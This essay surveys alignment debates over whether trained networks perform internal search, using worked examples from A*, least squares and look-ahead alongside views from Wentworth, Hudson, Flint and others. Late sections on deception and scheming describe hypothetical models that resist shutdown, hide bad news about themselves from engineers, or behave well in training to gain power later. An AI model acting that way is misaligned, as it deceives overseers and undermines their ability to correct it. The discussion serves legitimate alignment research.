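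*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) reports an attempt to retarget a small trained network. The agent has about five million weights and plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which it collects materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Many tasks depend on earlier ones, so the game seemed likely to reward planning. The experimenter trained probes on the agent's activations to predict its next achievement, or the next item it would gather or make. These probes were accurate, but so were probes that saw only the game screen data and the agent's inventory. The activations therefore showed no sign of a separate goal. Changing them along the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

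Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent further on a single reward, such as one for killing cows or one for making torches, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy. With the weights for two tasks transplanted together, the agent mostly pursued both. This apparent retargeting may involve more than a change of goal, because the transplanted weights came from practice at the new task and could also carry new skills or stronger habits. The experimenter cautiously concludes that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes, each tied to a particular goal, and no retargetable long-term planning. Results from one small agent are weak evidence about larger systems, but the experiment shows that a change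 of goal is good evidence of search only if nothing else changes with it.

### Methods that calculate the answer

Some methods return the best answer without considering any others. One is Gauss–Jordan elimination, which Vendrov gives as an example of something that is not search. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, it subtracts the second equation from the first to get 2y = 6, so y = 3 and x = 7. With a thousand unknowns, it repeats the same kind of step many more times.

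Vendrov pointed out that Wentworth's definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, and Wentworth did not try to exclude it. He answered that he uses "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" almost as synonyms, since both take in an objective and return something that scores well on it. If so, whether Gauss–Jordan elimination is a general-purpose search depends only on whether linear equations are a broad enough class of problems.

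Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, raised the same difficulty with least squares, the usual way of fitting a line to data. Suppose the data are the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the line has the form y = βx. The task is to find the β that minimizes the sum of the squared errors,

(2 − β)² + (3 − 2β)².

A formula gives the answer directly. Multiply each x by its y and add the results, then divide by the sum of the squared x values: β = (2 + 6) / (1 + 4) = 1.6. When there are several variables, the division becomes a matrix inversion, and the formula is

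β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the input data and y the values to fit. As long as the inverse exists, no other β has a smaller squared error.

The least-squares formula is retargetable in one sense, because it accepts any data and so can solve a huge range of problems. But it cannot use a different measure of error. Suppose you want the single number that best represents 1, 2 and 9. Least squares gives the mean, 4. Minimizing the sum of the absolute errors gives 2, and minimizing the largest error gives 5, so each requires another method. Wentworth's definition uses the phrase "problem or goal", but this formula can only take on new problems, because its goal is always to minimize squared error.

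The same issue arises with trained networks. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* studies small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on simple regression tasks. It constructs weights that make one layer of a simplified transformer change its data in the same way as a step of gradient descent on the squared error. The trained networks often behaved very similarly to gradient descent, and in some cases their weights matched the constructed ones. The paper calls such networks mesa-optimizers.

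The commenter nostalgebraist, quoted in the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, rejected the label. nostalgebraist argued that if an optimizer does not have to adapt when its objective changes, every program counts as one, for the same reason that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective. On this view, the networks had learned "gradient descent on squared error" as a fixed procedure, not as a method they could apply to other objectives. This is right on a strict reading of Wentworth's test. The networks run an algorithm that most people would call search, but nobody has shown that they can apply it to another objective.

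### Does the definition cover too much?

In the discussion under Vendrov's essay, one participant objected that Wentworth's description seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving problems. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work only on a small number of problems, because search is about solving problems in general. He added that AI researchers have historically used the word this way, and that the argument about mesa-optimizers relies on the same meaning. The historical claim is doubtful for ordinary usage, since a program that runs breadth-first search on a single fixed map is a search program by the textbook definition, although it solves only one problem.

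The commenter TurnTrout suggested "general-purpose planning" as a less misleading name. Wentworth kept "search" because he wanted readers to think of A* and other classical algorithms, and to notice how little they resemble babble and prune.

Sourbut prefers a narrower definition, reserving "search" for processes that propose options and then promote or demote them according to some evaluation. The evaluation does not have to predict consequences with a full model of the world. His *Deliberation Everywhere* similarly divides deliberation into proposal, promotion and action.

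On this view, the least-squares formula is a powerful heuristic, in the sense of a rule. Any search is done by whoever decides to use the formula. A statistician notices that the problem is a regression, remembers the formula, judges that it will work and applies it. She considers only one proposal, but Sourbut still counts this as deliberation because she could have judged otherwise. If there had been too many variables, for example, she might have judged that the inversion would take too long and looked for another method.

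This handles the calculation cases better than Wentworth's definition does, and it does not require a minimum number of candidates, as Vendrov's scale seems to. It also suggests an experiment in which researchers give the system a problem where its usual method fails and see whether the system rejects the method before using it. However, it requires researchers to look inside a network and decide whether some activity is a proposal and whether other activity is an evaluation of it, which Wentworth's definition avoided.

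Wentworth's definition has its own vague term, "broad", and counting the problems a system can solve does not make it precise. A maze with 100 squares has 9,900 pairs of different start and finish squares, and a table with a route for each pair would cover them all without any planning. Gauss–Jordan elimination can solve infinitely many sets of equations, but they are all of one kind.

Letting the walls vary as well greatly increases the number of problems. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 places for a wall between neighbouring squares, which allows 2¹⁸⁰ arrangements, or about 10⁵⁴. No table could store routes for them all, but a short A* program can handle any of them. One could therefore require that a system, to count as search, solve far more problems than it could have stored answers for. This would exclude lookup tables but not Gauss–Jordan elimination, which is also a short program that can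 solve an unlimited number of problems.

A more promising approach is to ask which goals someone can express in the form the system accepts. A* accepts any problem that can be written as states, actions and a goal test, which includes mazes, deliveries and many puzzles. Gauss–Jordan elimination accepts only linear equations, and most planning problems cannot be written that way. This difference explains why A* seems more general. We can describe a particular system's generality exactly by specifying the goals, the standard of success and the computing time allowed.

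The definition still sets no threshold for how broad the class of problems must be. The forum post's author raised this problem in response to nostalgebraist. If a prompt could switch a transformer between minimizing squared error, absolute error and largest error, would those three objectives make it a general optimizer? If switching objectives required editing the network, how much could someone change before it became a different network? The author suspected that there was no clear cutoff. There is also no single scale for measuring breadth, because the classes of problems that two systems can solve may barely overlap. Gauss–Jordan elimination can solve a thousand equations that most people could not, but it cannot plan a trip to the grocery store. Researchers can make "broad class" precise by stating a set of goals, then test whether a network is retargetable within that set. But the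 definition gives no general rule for choosing the set, so two researchers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the network searches.

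## Search and heuristics as two ends of one range

Neither counting candidates nor testing for generality settles where search begins, and some researchers doubt that a boundary exists. They treat search and heuristics, or learned rules, as two ends of one range, with many systems in between. In the discussion under *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a commenter asked why a network should have to do either pure search or none. The commenter expected a capable network to learn many rules about what usually works and use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov, who already treated search as a matter of degree, agreed.

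The main reason to think search and heuristics lie on a continuum is that a programmer can turn a search into a rule one piece at a time without changing the answer.

### From a search to a rule

Suppose a robot on an open grid can move one square at a time north, south, east or west, and its goal is ten steps due east. If all steps count equally, uniform-cost search always expands the unexpanded square nearest the start, without estimating the distance left to the goal. There are 4 squares one step away, 8 two steps away, and so on up to 36 nine steps away. If the search never expands the same square twice, it expands 1 + 4 + 8 + … + 36 = 181 squares before it expands any that are ten steps away, including the goal.

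A* does less work even with a poor estimate. Suppose the estimate is always half the true distance. The start then scores 0 + 5 = 5 and the goal scores 10 + 0 = 10, so the program has to expand only the 43 squares that score below 10. Of these, 27 lie east of the start.

With an exact estimate, the start scores 0 + 10, the next square east scores 1 + 9, and every other square on the direct route also scores 10. The squares beside the route score 12. A* expands the ten squares from the start to the one just before the goal, then selects the goal. The frontier also holds 21 squares beside the route or behind the start, but A* never expands them.

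Since the frontier is unused, the programmer can delete it. The new program evaluates the robot's four neighbouring squares, moves the robot to the one with the lowest estimate and discards the others. It cannot backtrack, but it never needs to, and it produces the same path as A*. It still compares neighbours at each step, evaluating 40 over the whole trip.

East comes out best in that comparison every time, so the programmer can delete the comparison too. This leaves a rule that outputs "east" on every square, which is a search reduced to one option per step.

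On an open grid, the exact distance can be calculated by adding the number of columns and the number of rows between the robot and the goal. On a map full of obstacles, someone would usually have to run a search to find the exact distances. The finished program may then find the same route without searching only because another program did the search earlier.

The example is also unusually simple because there is only one shortest route. If the goal were six steps east and four north, it would still be ten steps away, but all 35 squares in the rectangle between the start and the goal would lie on some shortest route, so they would all score 10. Even with an exact estimate, A* could expand from 10 to 34 squares before it selected the goal, depending on how it broke ties.

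### Depth and accuracy

The same idea applies to look-ahead, where a program represents future states and uses them to choose its present action. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V₀ is a learned estimate of how much reward a state will lead to. A program can improve on this estimate by looking d steps ahead:

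V_d(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV_{d−1}(s′) ].

For each action, the program adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, then takes the highest total. To get the value of the next state, it repeats the calculation with one step fewer, until it reaches V₀. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that multi-step look-ahead is a special case of one-step look-ahead. The program compares only its immediate actions, using a value function that contains the rest of the search. It then carries out the first action of its best plan, discards the rest and plans again from the next state. Engineers have long used this arrangement, called model predictive control, to run chemical plants.

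If V₀ is exact, every deeper V_d is also exact, so looking ahead more than one step cannot improve the choice. The idle frontier is a special case of this.

Suppose instead that V₀ is wrong by at most ε in any state. If the program predicts rewards and next states correctly, the only error inside the brackets comes from the estimate, which is discounted by γ. Each step of look-ahead therefore multiplies the error bound by γ. A program looking d steps ahead compares its immediate actions using V_{d−1}, which is wrong by at most γ^{d−1}ε.

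How much reward could this error cost? Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, quote a result by Singh and Yee for programs that look one step ahead. If the value function is wrong by at most e, the program loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ) compared with the best possible policy. The 2 is there because the estimate may be too high for a bad state and too low for a good one. Dividing by 1 − γ allows for the program making the same mistake at every later step, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Substituting γ^{d−1}ε for e gives the maximum loss for d-step look-ahead:

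2γ^d ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the maximum loss is 18 at a depth of one step, about 12 at five steps, 7 at ten steps and 2.4 at twenty. A more accurate estimate also lowers the maximum loss. At a depth of one step, reducing ε from 1 to 0.39 lowers it to about 7, the same reduction as searching nine steps deeper with the original estimate.

The formula covers the worst case and can be far too pessimistic. If the reward at every step is between 0 and 1, no policy can get a total reward above 10 at this discount factor, so a guarantee of losing no more than 18 is useless. A large error also doesn't always lead to bad choices. An estimate that is 100 too high in every state has an ε of 100 but still ranks the actions perfectly. If γ is 1, as on the grid, later steps count as much as earlier ones and the formula gives no limit.

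Depth and accuracy also require different kinds of work. The work of searching grows exponentially with depth, because each extra step multiplies the number of sequences to examine. A good estimator takes little computation to use but must first be trained. *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how depth can replace part of the training. It analyses a method that improves a policy over K rounds, with a tree search of depth d in each. The part of the final loss that comes from a poor starting policy shrinks in proportion to γ^{Kd}. Ten rounds at depth two and two rounds at depth ten would therefore reduce this part equally, to about 12% when γ is 0.9, but the deeper searches would take far more computation.

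More depth helps only if the program can predict what its actions will do. A program that has learned its model from data will make mistakes, and these accumulate as it looks further ahead. Sikchi and colleagues show that looking further ahead makes performance depend less on errors in the value function and more on errors in the model. Looking further ahead is therefore most useful when the value function is less reliable than the model. They trained a value function without look-ahead, then let the agent plan ahead with a learned model when it acted. This improved performance on simulated robotics tasks, including walking, handling objects and driving a small car.

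A program with no estimate, for which V₀ is zero everywhere, is at the opposite extreme from the rule "east" and must rely entirely on search depth. Suppose each step on the grid carries a penalty of 1. A nine-step look-ahead gives every sequence a total penalty of 9, so the program has no reason to prefer east. A ten-step look-ahead can reach the goal, and if reaching it earns a reward, the program can identify the right plan.

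Well-known game programs strike different balances between depth of look-ahead and accuracy of evaluation. According to Bertsekas, AlphaZero looks many moves ahead and then evaluates positions with a neural network. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, looks only a short way ahead, but its 1996 version then simulates more of the game before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's network can also pick a move without look-ahead, but the program does not play these moves directly because, Bertsekas says, they are too inaccurate. He reports a belief that long look-ahead has contributed more than the trained network to the success of AlphaZero and similar chess programs.

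For programs like these, it is more useful to ask how much they search than whether they search. An engineer can reduce the search depth and measure how much worse the program plays, which shows how much the look-ahead contributes. This is harder with a trained network, because its parts are not labelled "depth" and "estimate".

### Looking for the parts of a search

In *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), alignment researcher Rubi Hudson considers what to look for inside such a network and doubts that Demski's distinction between selection and control would sort the cases cleanly. A thermostat is a standard example of control, but one could also say it searches over two options, "up" and "down". Conversely, most searches use heuristics to decide which options to consider and how good they are. Hudson concludes that inside a neural network, selection and control are both "variations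 on a pile of heuristics".

The thermostat example is weaker than it looks, because any rule with two possible outputs has two "options" in this sense, including a rule that turns on a lamp when it gets dark. On the grid, the rule "east" has one possible output and the best-neighbour program has four, but more importantly, only the program evaluates its options. Hudson's case is stronger for searches that depend on heuristics, since AlphaZero's network contributes to almost every choice its tree search makes.

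Hudson compares babble and prune, gradient descent and binary search to find out what searches have in common. Binary search starts with every option and discards half of those left at each step, as when someone looks up a name in a phone book by opening it in the middle. The three methods start from different sets of options and change them in different ways.

Hudson therefore breaks search into substeps and lists ten:

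- **Generating** adds new options, and **eliminating** removes old ones.
- **Evaluating** gives options a score, while **comparing** ranks them without a score.
- **Modifying** changes an option's properties.
- **Merging** replaces a set of options with a smaller set, and **splitting** does the reverse.
- **Thinking** leaves the options alone but changes how the system looks at the input.
- **Rearranging** puts the same options in a different order or in different groups.
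- **Selecting** narrows down the options for later steps, or makes the final choice.

The options can be outcomes or intermediate points as well as actions. A system could choose a good outcome and work backwards or, in a maze, start with the narrow passages. It could also handle many options as a group, much as A* did when it ruled out every route through C on the delivery robot's map.

Hudson then proposes a definition broad enough to cover all these cases. A search uses its input, its background assumptions or both to generate sets of possible actions, outcomes or intermediate points. It repeatedly uses these sets to generate new ones and ends by choosing a single action. Hudson believes this definition includes everything anyone could reasonably call search, but considers it useless because it gives researchers so little idea what to look for.

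This criticism is right, and the definition may be even broader than Hudson suggests. Each layer of a network computes new activations from old ones. If a researcher can call those activations "options", any network that picks a move fits the definition. The researcher could instead look only for a particular algorithm, such as A*, but the network might use a method unlike any known algorithm, which the researcher would then miss.

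Hudson suggests looking for individual substeps of search instead. "Evaluating" is easier to define than "search", and a researcher who finds one substep can look at what feeds into it and what uses its output. Following the substeps through training might also show when a network is close to being able to search. Finding the options a network is considering would be useful even without the rest of the process, because it would be a warning if they included, for example, ways to deceive people.

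Hudson acknowledges two difficulties. First, researchers can describe the same computation in different ways, since merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other. Second, many combinations of substeps may have no consistent objective, in which case finding the search would not reveal a goal or allow anyone to change it. Hudson wrote most of the essay in 2022 and had become more pessimistic by the time it came out, concluding that looking for search may not be worth the effort.

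On the grid, A* and the best-neighbour program both generate squares, evaluate them, compare them and select one, so a list of substeps would hardly distinguish them. Of the two, only A* keeps the squares it passed over and can return to them. Researchers would therefore have to find out how the substeps are connected, especially whether the result of one evaluation affects what the network evaluates next.

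### A stack of heuristics

The 2023 forum post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that networks in the middle of the range will resemble a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. That is too little time for a careful tree search, so the grandmaster relies on heuristics, or learned rules. These come from years of play, and many come from searches the grandmaster once did with more time. The post describes such a decision as an approximation to an optimization procedure, even though the grandmaster is not optimizing at that moment.

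Even with more time, human players look at only a few lines of play, ignore most moves without checking them and skip steps they already know, so they aren't running a textbook tree search. In a familiar position, a strong player might know the best play for the next five rounds without working it out. As players improve, they ignore more of the tree and skip more steps, so their search becomes harder to tell apart from recall.

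*Clarifying mesa-optimization* expects neural networks to use a similar "stack of heuristics" that borrows parts of several optimization methods. It contrasts this with "clean" algorithms, which repeat the same simple step and would be easy to write as a short program. As evidence that heuristics can work well, it notes that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, still plays Go very well without its tree search, with an Elo rating (the usual measure of playing strength) of 3,055. The post does not treat this as proof of internal search, since the network might simulate moves or might have rules good enough that it doesn't need to.

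The post also makes predictions that experiments could refute. One concerns the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 4 kilograms. One item weighs 3 kilograms and is worth 5, and two others weigh 2 kilograms each and are worth 3 each. An obvious heuristic is to take the item with the highest value per kilogram first. This selects the 3-kilogram item and leaves no room for the two lighter ones, which together are worth 6.

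The standard exact method, dynamic programming, solves smaller versions of the problem first. It considers one item at a time and records the best value for every weight limit up to 4 kilograms:

best value with the item = the item's value + the best value for the weight that is left.

If this total is higher than the best value without the item, the program replaces the old entry. With only one of the lighter items, the best value for a 2-kilogram limit is 3. When the program processes the other light item at a 4-kilogram limit, it adds that item's value of 3 to the stored 3 and gets 6, which is more than the 5 from the heavy item.

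According to the post, a network trained on small knapsack problems will learn rules that share features with this method and the recursive one but are otherwise different. The post predicts the same for networks that solve mazes or play chess.

The knapsack prediction is the easiest to test, because dynamic programming produces specific intermediate values. Researchers could look for these values in the activations, change one and check whether the answer changes as the method implies. One commenter predicted the opposite result for a network with more layers than the largest weight in the problem. One of the post's authors replied that finding dynamic programming in a network would change his view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit".

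Chess and mazes are harder to use as tests because both sides could claim the same result as support. For example, a network might compare three moves, look two steps ahead and use a stored rule for the rest. Supporters of the post's theory could call this a stack of heuristics with some features of optimization, and opponents could call it a search with good heuristics. A clear test would have to specify in advance how much repetition, or how many steps of look-ahead, would count against the theory.

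Another prediction is that GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, does not call an internal optimizer when it suggests a chess move, and that it uses a different circuit (a group of connected components that carries out a task) when it suggests a Go move. A single tree-search algorithm could in principle handle both games, so a shared circuit would be good evidence against the post's theory. Separate circuits would be weaker evidence for it, because a network might contain two copies of the same search, one for each game, just as a computer may have a chess program and a Go program that both use MCTS.

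*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that mesa-optimization will probably increase gradually from one generation of models to the next, because a stack of heuristics can grow a little at a time, although sudden jumps are possible. If the increase is gradual, AI safety researchers would have time to study mesa-optimization in weaker models, but they should not expect a clear sign that a model has started to optimize. The post also argues that findings about search in toy networks probably would not carry over to large ones. It compares studying toy networks to studying how babies plan hand movements in order to understand how adults would plan to take over the world.

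The comparison is probably too pessimistic. If the knapsack experiment did find dynamic programming in a small network, it would at least show that training can produce a clean algorithm. The post's co-author evidently agreed that such results matter, since he said in the discussion that he was looking for evidence from small models against his own hypothesis.

### Can everything be a heuristic?

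The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* goes further and proposes the Heuristics Hypothesis. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that a network learns from its training data, such as a lookup or a piece of arithmetic. Each layer contains several heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. In one example, a heuristic adds 5 to the network's evidence for a dog when it detects both a dog's ears and snout.

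"All there is" means that a bag of heuristics is a useful description of any neural network's computation. On this view, networks handle new situations by combining learned heuristics in new ways. "All you need" is a forecast that learning and combining more heuristics will be enough to produce very powerful AI. The author is less confident about this forecast and labels the whole essay as theorizing outside the author's expertise.

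The hypothesis allows for search and planning, and proposes that researchers think of both as built from heuristics. This is reasonable, because any search program is also built from simple parts. On the grid, A* adds two numbers, finds the lowest total and looks up a square's neighbours. Each operation would count as a heuristic under the essay's definition, yet together they make up a search. Showing that a network consists of simple rules therefore does not rule out search.

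This flexibility also makes the hypothesis hard to test. The author concedes that one can break almost any computation into heuristics if the bag is large enough. The further claim that people will be able to understand these heuristics could still fail. The author guesses that a single forward pass might involve between a thousand and a million of them. An explanation would have to match what the network computes, include everything relevant and nothing else, and be understandable.

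One commenter objected that understandable parts do not guarantee an understandable whole. Each logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but a list of all the gates would explain very little about the computer's software. The commenter suggested making the hypothesis more precise, for instance by requiring that each heuristic depend directly on fewer than five earlier ones, or that a model contain fewer than 50 layers of them. The author agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger, but preferred to do more experiments before choosing any.

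Another exchange under the essay concerned a result that both sides can easily explain. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". A shift of 13 is by far the most common online. If a language model relied only on rules for familiar cases, it should be best at decoding that shift. If it worked through the alphabet letter by letter, it should be best at small shifts, which take fewer steps. A commenter cited results in which GPT-4 was unusually good at shifts of 13 but also did better on small shifts than familiarity would predict, and took this as evidence of both memorized rules and noisy reasoning.

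The essay's author suggested that the model might instead have a rule for moving a letter by one place and a limited ability to apply such rules in sequence. This would also make small shifts easier, but it is hard to see how it differs from a noisy algorithm, and the author accepted that the commenter's definition of "algorithm" might include it. The results fit both descriptions. A better test would identify the one-place rule inside the network, disable it and see which shifts the model could still decode.

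### When the goal or the map changes

The original grid problem cannot distinguish the procedures by their routes, since they all take the same one. Changing the problem separates them.

Suppose the goal moves to a square ten steps north of the start. A programmer changes the goal test but not the stored estimates, which still give distances to the old goal. Or suppose the goal stays in the east, but a wall five squares long, centred on the route, appears halfway along it. The shortest route now takes 16 steps, but the estimates still ignore the wall.

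| Procedure | Original problem | Goal moves north | Wall across the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | Expands 181 squares, then reaches the goal | Expands 181 squares, then reaches the goal | Expands 458 squares, then reaches the goal |
| A* with the original estimates | Expands 10 squares, then reaches the goal | Expands at least 371 squares, then reaches the goal | Expands at least 38 squares, then reaches the goal |
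| Best neighbour with the original estimates | Walks straight to the goal | Walks to the old goal and moves back and forth there | Gets stuck moving back and forth at the wall |
| The rule "east" | Walks straight to the goal | Walks past the old goal and continues east | Gets stuck against the wall |

When the goal moves, the old estimates steer A* in the wrong direction, and it expands about twice as many squares as uniform-cost search, which uses no estimates. A* still finds a shortest route because its frontier includes squares with poor estimates. The best-neighbour program has discarded those squares, so it can only follow its estimates, which lead to the old goal.

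These results support treating search and heuristics as two ends of a range while still distinguishing between them. As parts of uniform-cost search are deleted until only "east" remains, no single deletion is obviously the point where search stops. But the two ends behave very differently when the problem changes, so the vague boundary between them doesn't justify calling a thermostat a search program.

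They also show that one range is not enough to describe the differences. Suppose the programmer replaces the stored estimates with the formula that counts the columns and rows to the robot's current goal. The best-neighbour program then goes straight to the northern goal, evaluating only 40 squares. It searches much less than A* does with the old estimates, yet it handles the new goal better. The number of options a procedure compares is therefore a separate property from how well its estimates adapt to a new goal. This is why Shah wanted to know what would happen to the heuristics if someone retargeted a search.

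The formula ignores obstacles, so it does not help with the wall. The programmer could give the best-neighbour program exact distances around the wall, but calculating them would normally take a search. A procedure can thus adapt to a new goal and still fail on a new map. To find out how a network will behave after a change, an experimenter has to test it on both new goals and new maps, with problems that differ enough from the training data that stored answers won't cover them.

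In the discussion under his essay, Vendrov suspected that, at a given level of capability, search is more brittle than control and more likely to misgeneralize catastrophically. Only the searches in the table reach the goal in every case, which seems to count against this, but the table assumes that each search has the right goal test. If the programmer moved the goal north without updating the test, and a wall then appeared on the route east, A* would go around the wall to the old goal, while the rule "east" would stop at the wall.

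## Judging a system by what it achieves, whether or not it searches

In that last example, A* did worse than the rule "east" because it got around the wall and reached the wrong square. A table that stored the right move for every square of the walled map would have reached the same square without searching. Either program would be the same problem for anyone who wanted to keep the robot away from that square. Some alignment researchers therefore ask what a system reliably brings about and set aside what happens inside it.

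### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of outcomes from a larger set of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. He calls the starting points the basin of attraction. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone nudges it. Billiard balls don't qualify, because a nudge changes where they stop. A bottle cap doesn't either, because it keeps water in but doesn't bring back a drop that is already outside.

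One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². At each step it updates its estimate:

x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

From a start of 1, the estimate moves to 1.004 and eventually settles at 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 3 partway through, the next step takes it to 2.916, and it eventually returns to 1.414. Flint's claim that any starting number will work isn't quite right. A start of −1 leads to −1.414, and a start of 25 overshoots further at every step and never settles. Both exceptions fit his more general point that every basin has a boundary, beyond which the system no longer moves towards its target.

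Some optimizing systems are more robust than others. A robot that moves the ball toward the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier that would otherwise stop it, so the valley with the robot is a more robust optimizing system than the valley alone. The definition covers the whole system and does not require a separate part that does the optimizing. A tree, for example, has no such part but can grow back after someone cuts it off at the base.

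A neural network on its own only turns numbers into other numbers, so we have to connect it to something to apply the definition. One commenter on the essay suggested that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that task. The object's generality then depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are and how well it does on them. The commenter admitted that accounting software qualifies under this definition, because together with an accountant it reliably produces correct accounts.

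Another commenter objected that the definition seems to leave out direct calculation. A program that minimizes a function by solving an equation returns the best answer but has no intermediate estimate to disturb. The objection is fair for a program that runs once and prints a number. If the program controlled a heater and recalculated every minute, the room would return to its target temperature after someone opened a window, so the whole system would meet the definition.

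### Steering without search

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, used Flint's idea to describe trained networks. He calls a model consequentialist if it achieves goals in the world despite some disturbance, whatever method it uses. Mesa-optimizers, in the 2019 sense, are the consequentialist models that use explicit search. Other consequentialist models might use algebra or a large collection of learned rules. Gao was still unsure of his conclusions when he published the argument.

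His first example is the policy network of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, playing without its tree search. The network steers the game towards a win even though its opponent tries to prevent this with every move. We can see this without knowing whether the network searches internally.

The extreme case is a lookup table that contains the best answer for every situation. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a table could store the best move for each one and never lose. Hubinger and colleagues say such a table can never be a mesa-optimizer, but on Gao's definition it is consequentialist. No one could build such a table for Go, which has more legal positions than there are atoms in the observable universe. The lookup table example shows only that a system can, in principle, achieve a goal without searching when it acts.

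Demski (2021) points out in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that a realistic network that doesn't search would have to compress what it knows. It would use rules that cover many situations, and those rules could lead it in the wrong direction in a new one. Demski argues that a searching model and a non-searching model that are equally effective are equally concerning, because their effects are the same. If models that don't search turn out to be less dangerous, they will be easier to guard against, but that is no reason to leave them out. Judging systems by what they achieve also means researchers don't have to decide where search begins.

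This is the best argument for the behavioural view, but it applies only if the two models are equally effective in the situations where the damage would occur, not just in training.

### Deception without search

Gao thinks any consequentialist model could competently pursue the wrong goal, whether or not it searches. It might then try to acquire resources or avoid being switched off, since these help with almost any goal.

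Gao admits that it is harder to explain how a model that doesn't search would start to deceive people. A searching model can generate a lie that never came up in training and check whether it would work. A model without search has to learn in some other way that deception is useful, and Gao suggests two. Its training data may contain examples of deception, so a language model that imitates a deceptive character could use the same methods. Or deception may come naturally with skill at achieving goals, so that avoiding it takes extra work. Suppose a model learns to leave out bad news because users rate those answers higher. The same habit could lead it to leave out bad news about itself when engineers question it, even if it never predicts how they would respond.

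Scheming, in which a model behaves well during training in order to gain power later, requires more than a fixed set of habits. A schemer behaves well because it has calculated that this will help it, and it has to be ready to stop when it gets a chance to gain power. A model that was helpful only out of habit would go on being helpful. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the example of AlphaStar, a model trained to play the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar adapts to different situations in order to win, but it would have to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan for power.

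Carlsmith holds this view tentatively, but it limits Gao's claim. Learned rules could plausibly produce many kinds of deception, but a long-term plan to deceive seems to need explicit reasoning about consequences. Even that reasoning might not count as search on the narrow view, because a model could work out one plan without comparing it with others.

### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model can be goal-directed. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the beliefs and skills that serve it. He describes this as a "goal slot" attached to a goal-pursuing engine, which would make the system retargetable. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

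He places people somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do a task they have never done before, but they also take a cookie just because they walked past the jar. Relying on rules of thumb can be an advantage. A bond trader with good ones will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules might fail in the cryptocurrency market.

In a messy system, changing the goal can also change how well the system performs. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him gentler with the animals. If networks are like this, we cannot assume that a model trained to have a new goal will pursue it as skillfully as it pursued the old one.

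People show that messy systems can still be dangerous. The 2019 definition fits people only loosely, so their example supports the behavioural view. However, a messy system's actions are harder to predict from a goal, because many of them depend on which habit a situation triggers.

Researchers also disagree about what to call such models. Demski used "mesa-controller" for any learned strategy that effectively steers towards an objective. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that this seemed to include every capable system and preferred the term "competent policy". Researchers could then say that some competent policies search, some learn, some do both and some do neither.

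Ngo's term is clearer, but it is little help in predicting what a policy will do outside training. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who will say only that a model is a policy that reliably gets high reward on its training data. The sceptic does not predict that the model's behaviour in other situations will be directed at any one goal. Most arguments about the danger of AI rely on that prediction, so competence alone is not enough to support them.

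In response to Ngo, Demski wanted to add the condition that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic. A system that answers each question without regard for later effects may be very competent, but it does not systematically steer the world toward any particular outcome. Demski had not settled on a definition of "myopic".

### The image classifier

A system can turn many inputs into few outputs without being an optimizer. An image classifier may sort an enormous number of possible pictures into a thousand labels, but hardly anyone worries that this makes it a powerful optimizer. Flint says that a network that identifies faces is not an optimizing system. His definition supports this, because a classifier has no particular outcome that it returns to. If you replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck, the label changes from "cat" to "truck", and nothing pushes it back.

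A critic could choose a different target, such as any state in which the label on a screen matches the picture. A classifier that runs once still doesn't count as an optimizing system, because it won't correct the label if someone changes it afterwards. But a camera that reruns the classifier thirty times a second would restore the correct label almost immediately, which would make it a weak optimizing system. It would be harmless because it steers only a label. How dangerous a system is also depends on which part of the world it steers, and Demski's condition about myopia is an attempt to capture this.

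AlphaGo's policy network is much like a classifier with moves as its labels, but people use it in a way that lets its outputs affect its later inputs. Someone plays the move it selects, the opponent replies, and the network receives the new position. An image classifier connected to a car's brakes would also affect which images it receives next. The same weights can therefore be part of an optimizing system in one setting and not in another, so inspecting the weights alone cannot show whether the system optimizes.

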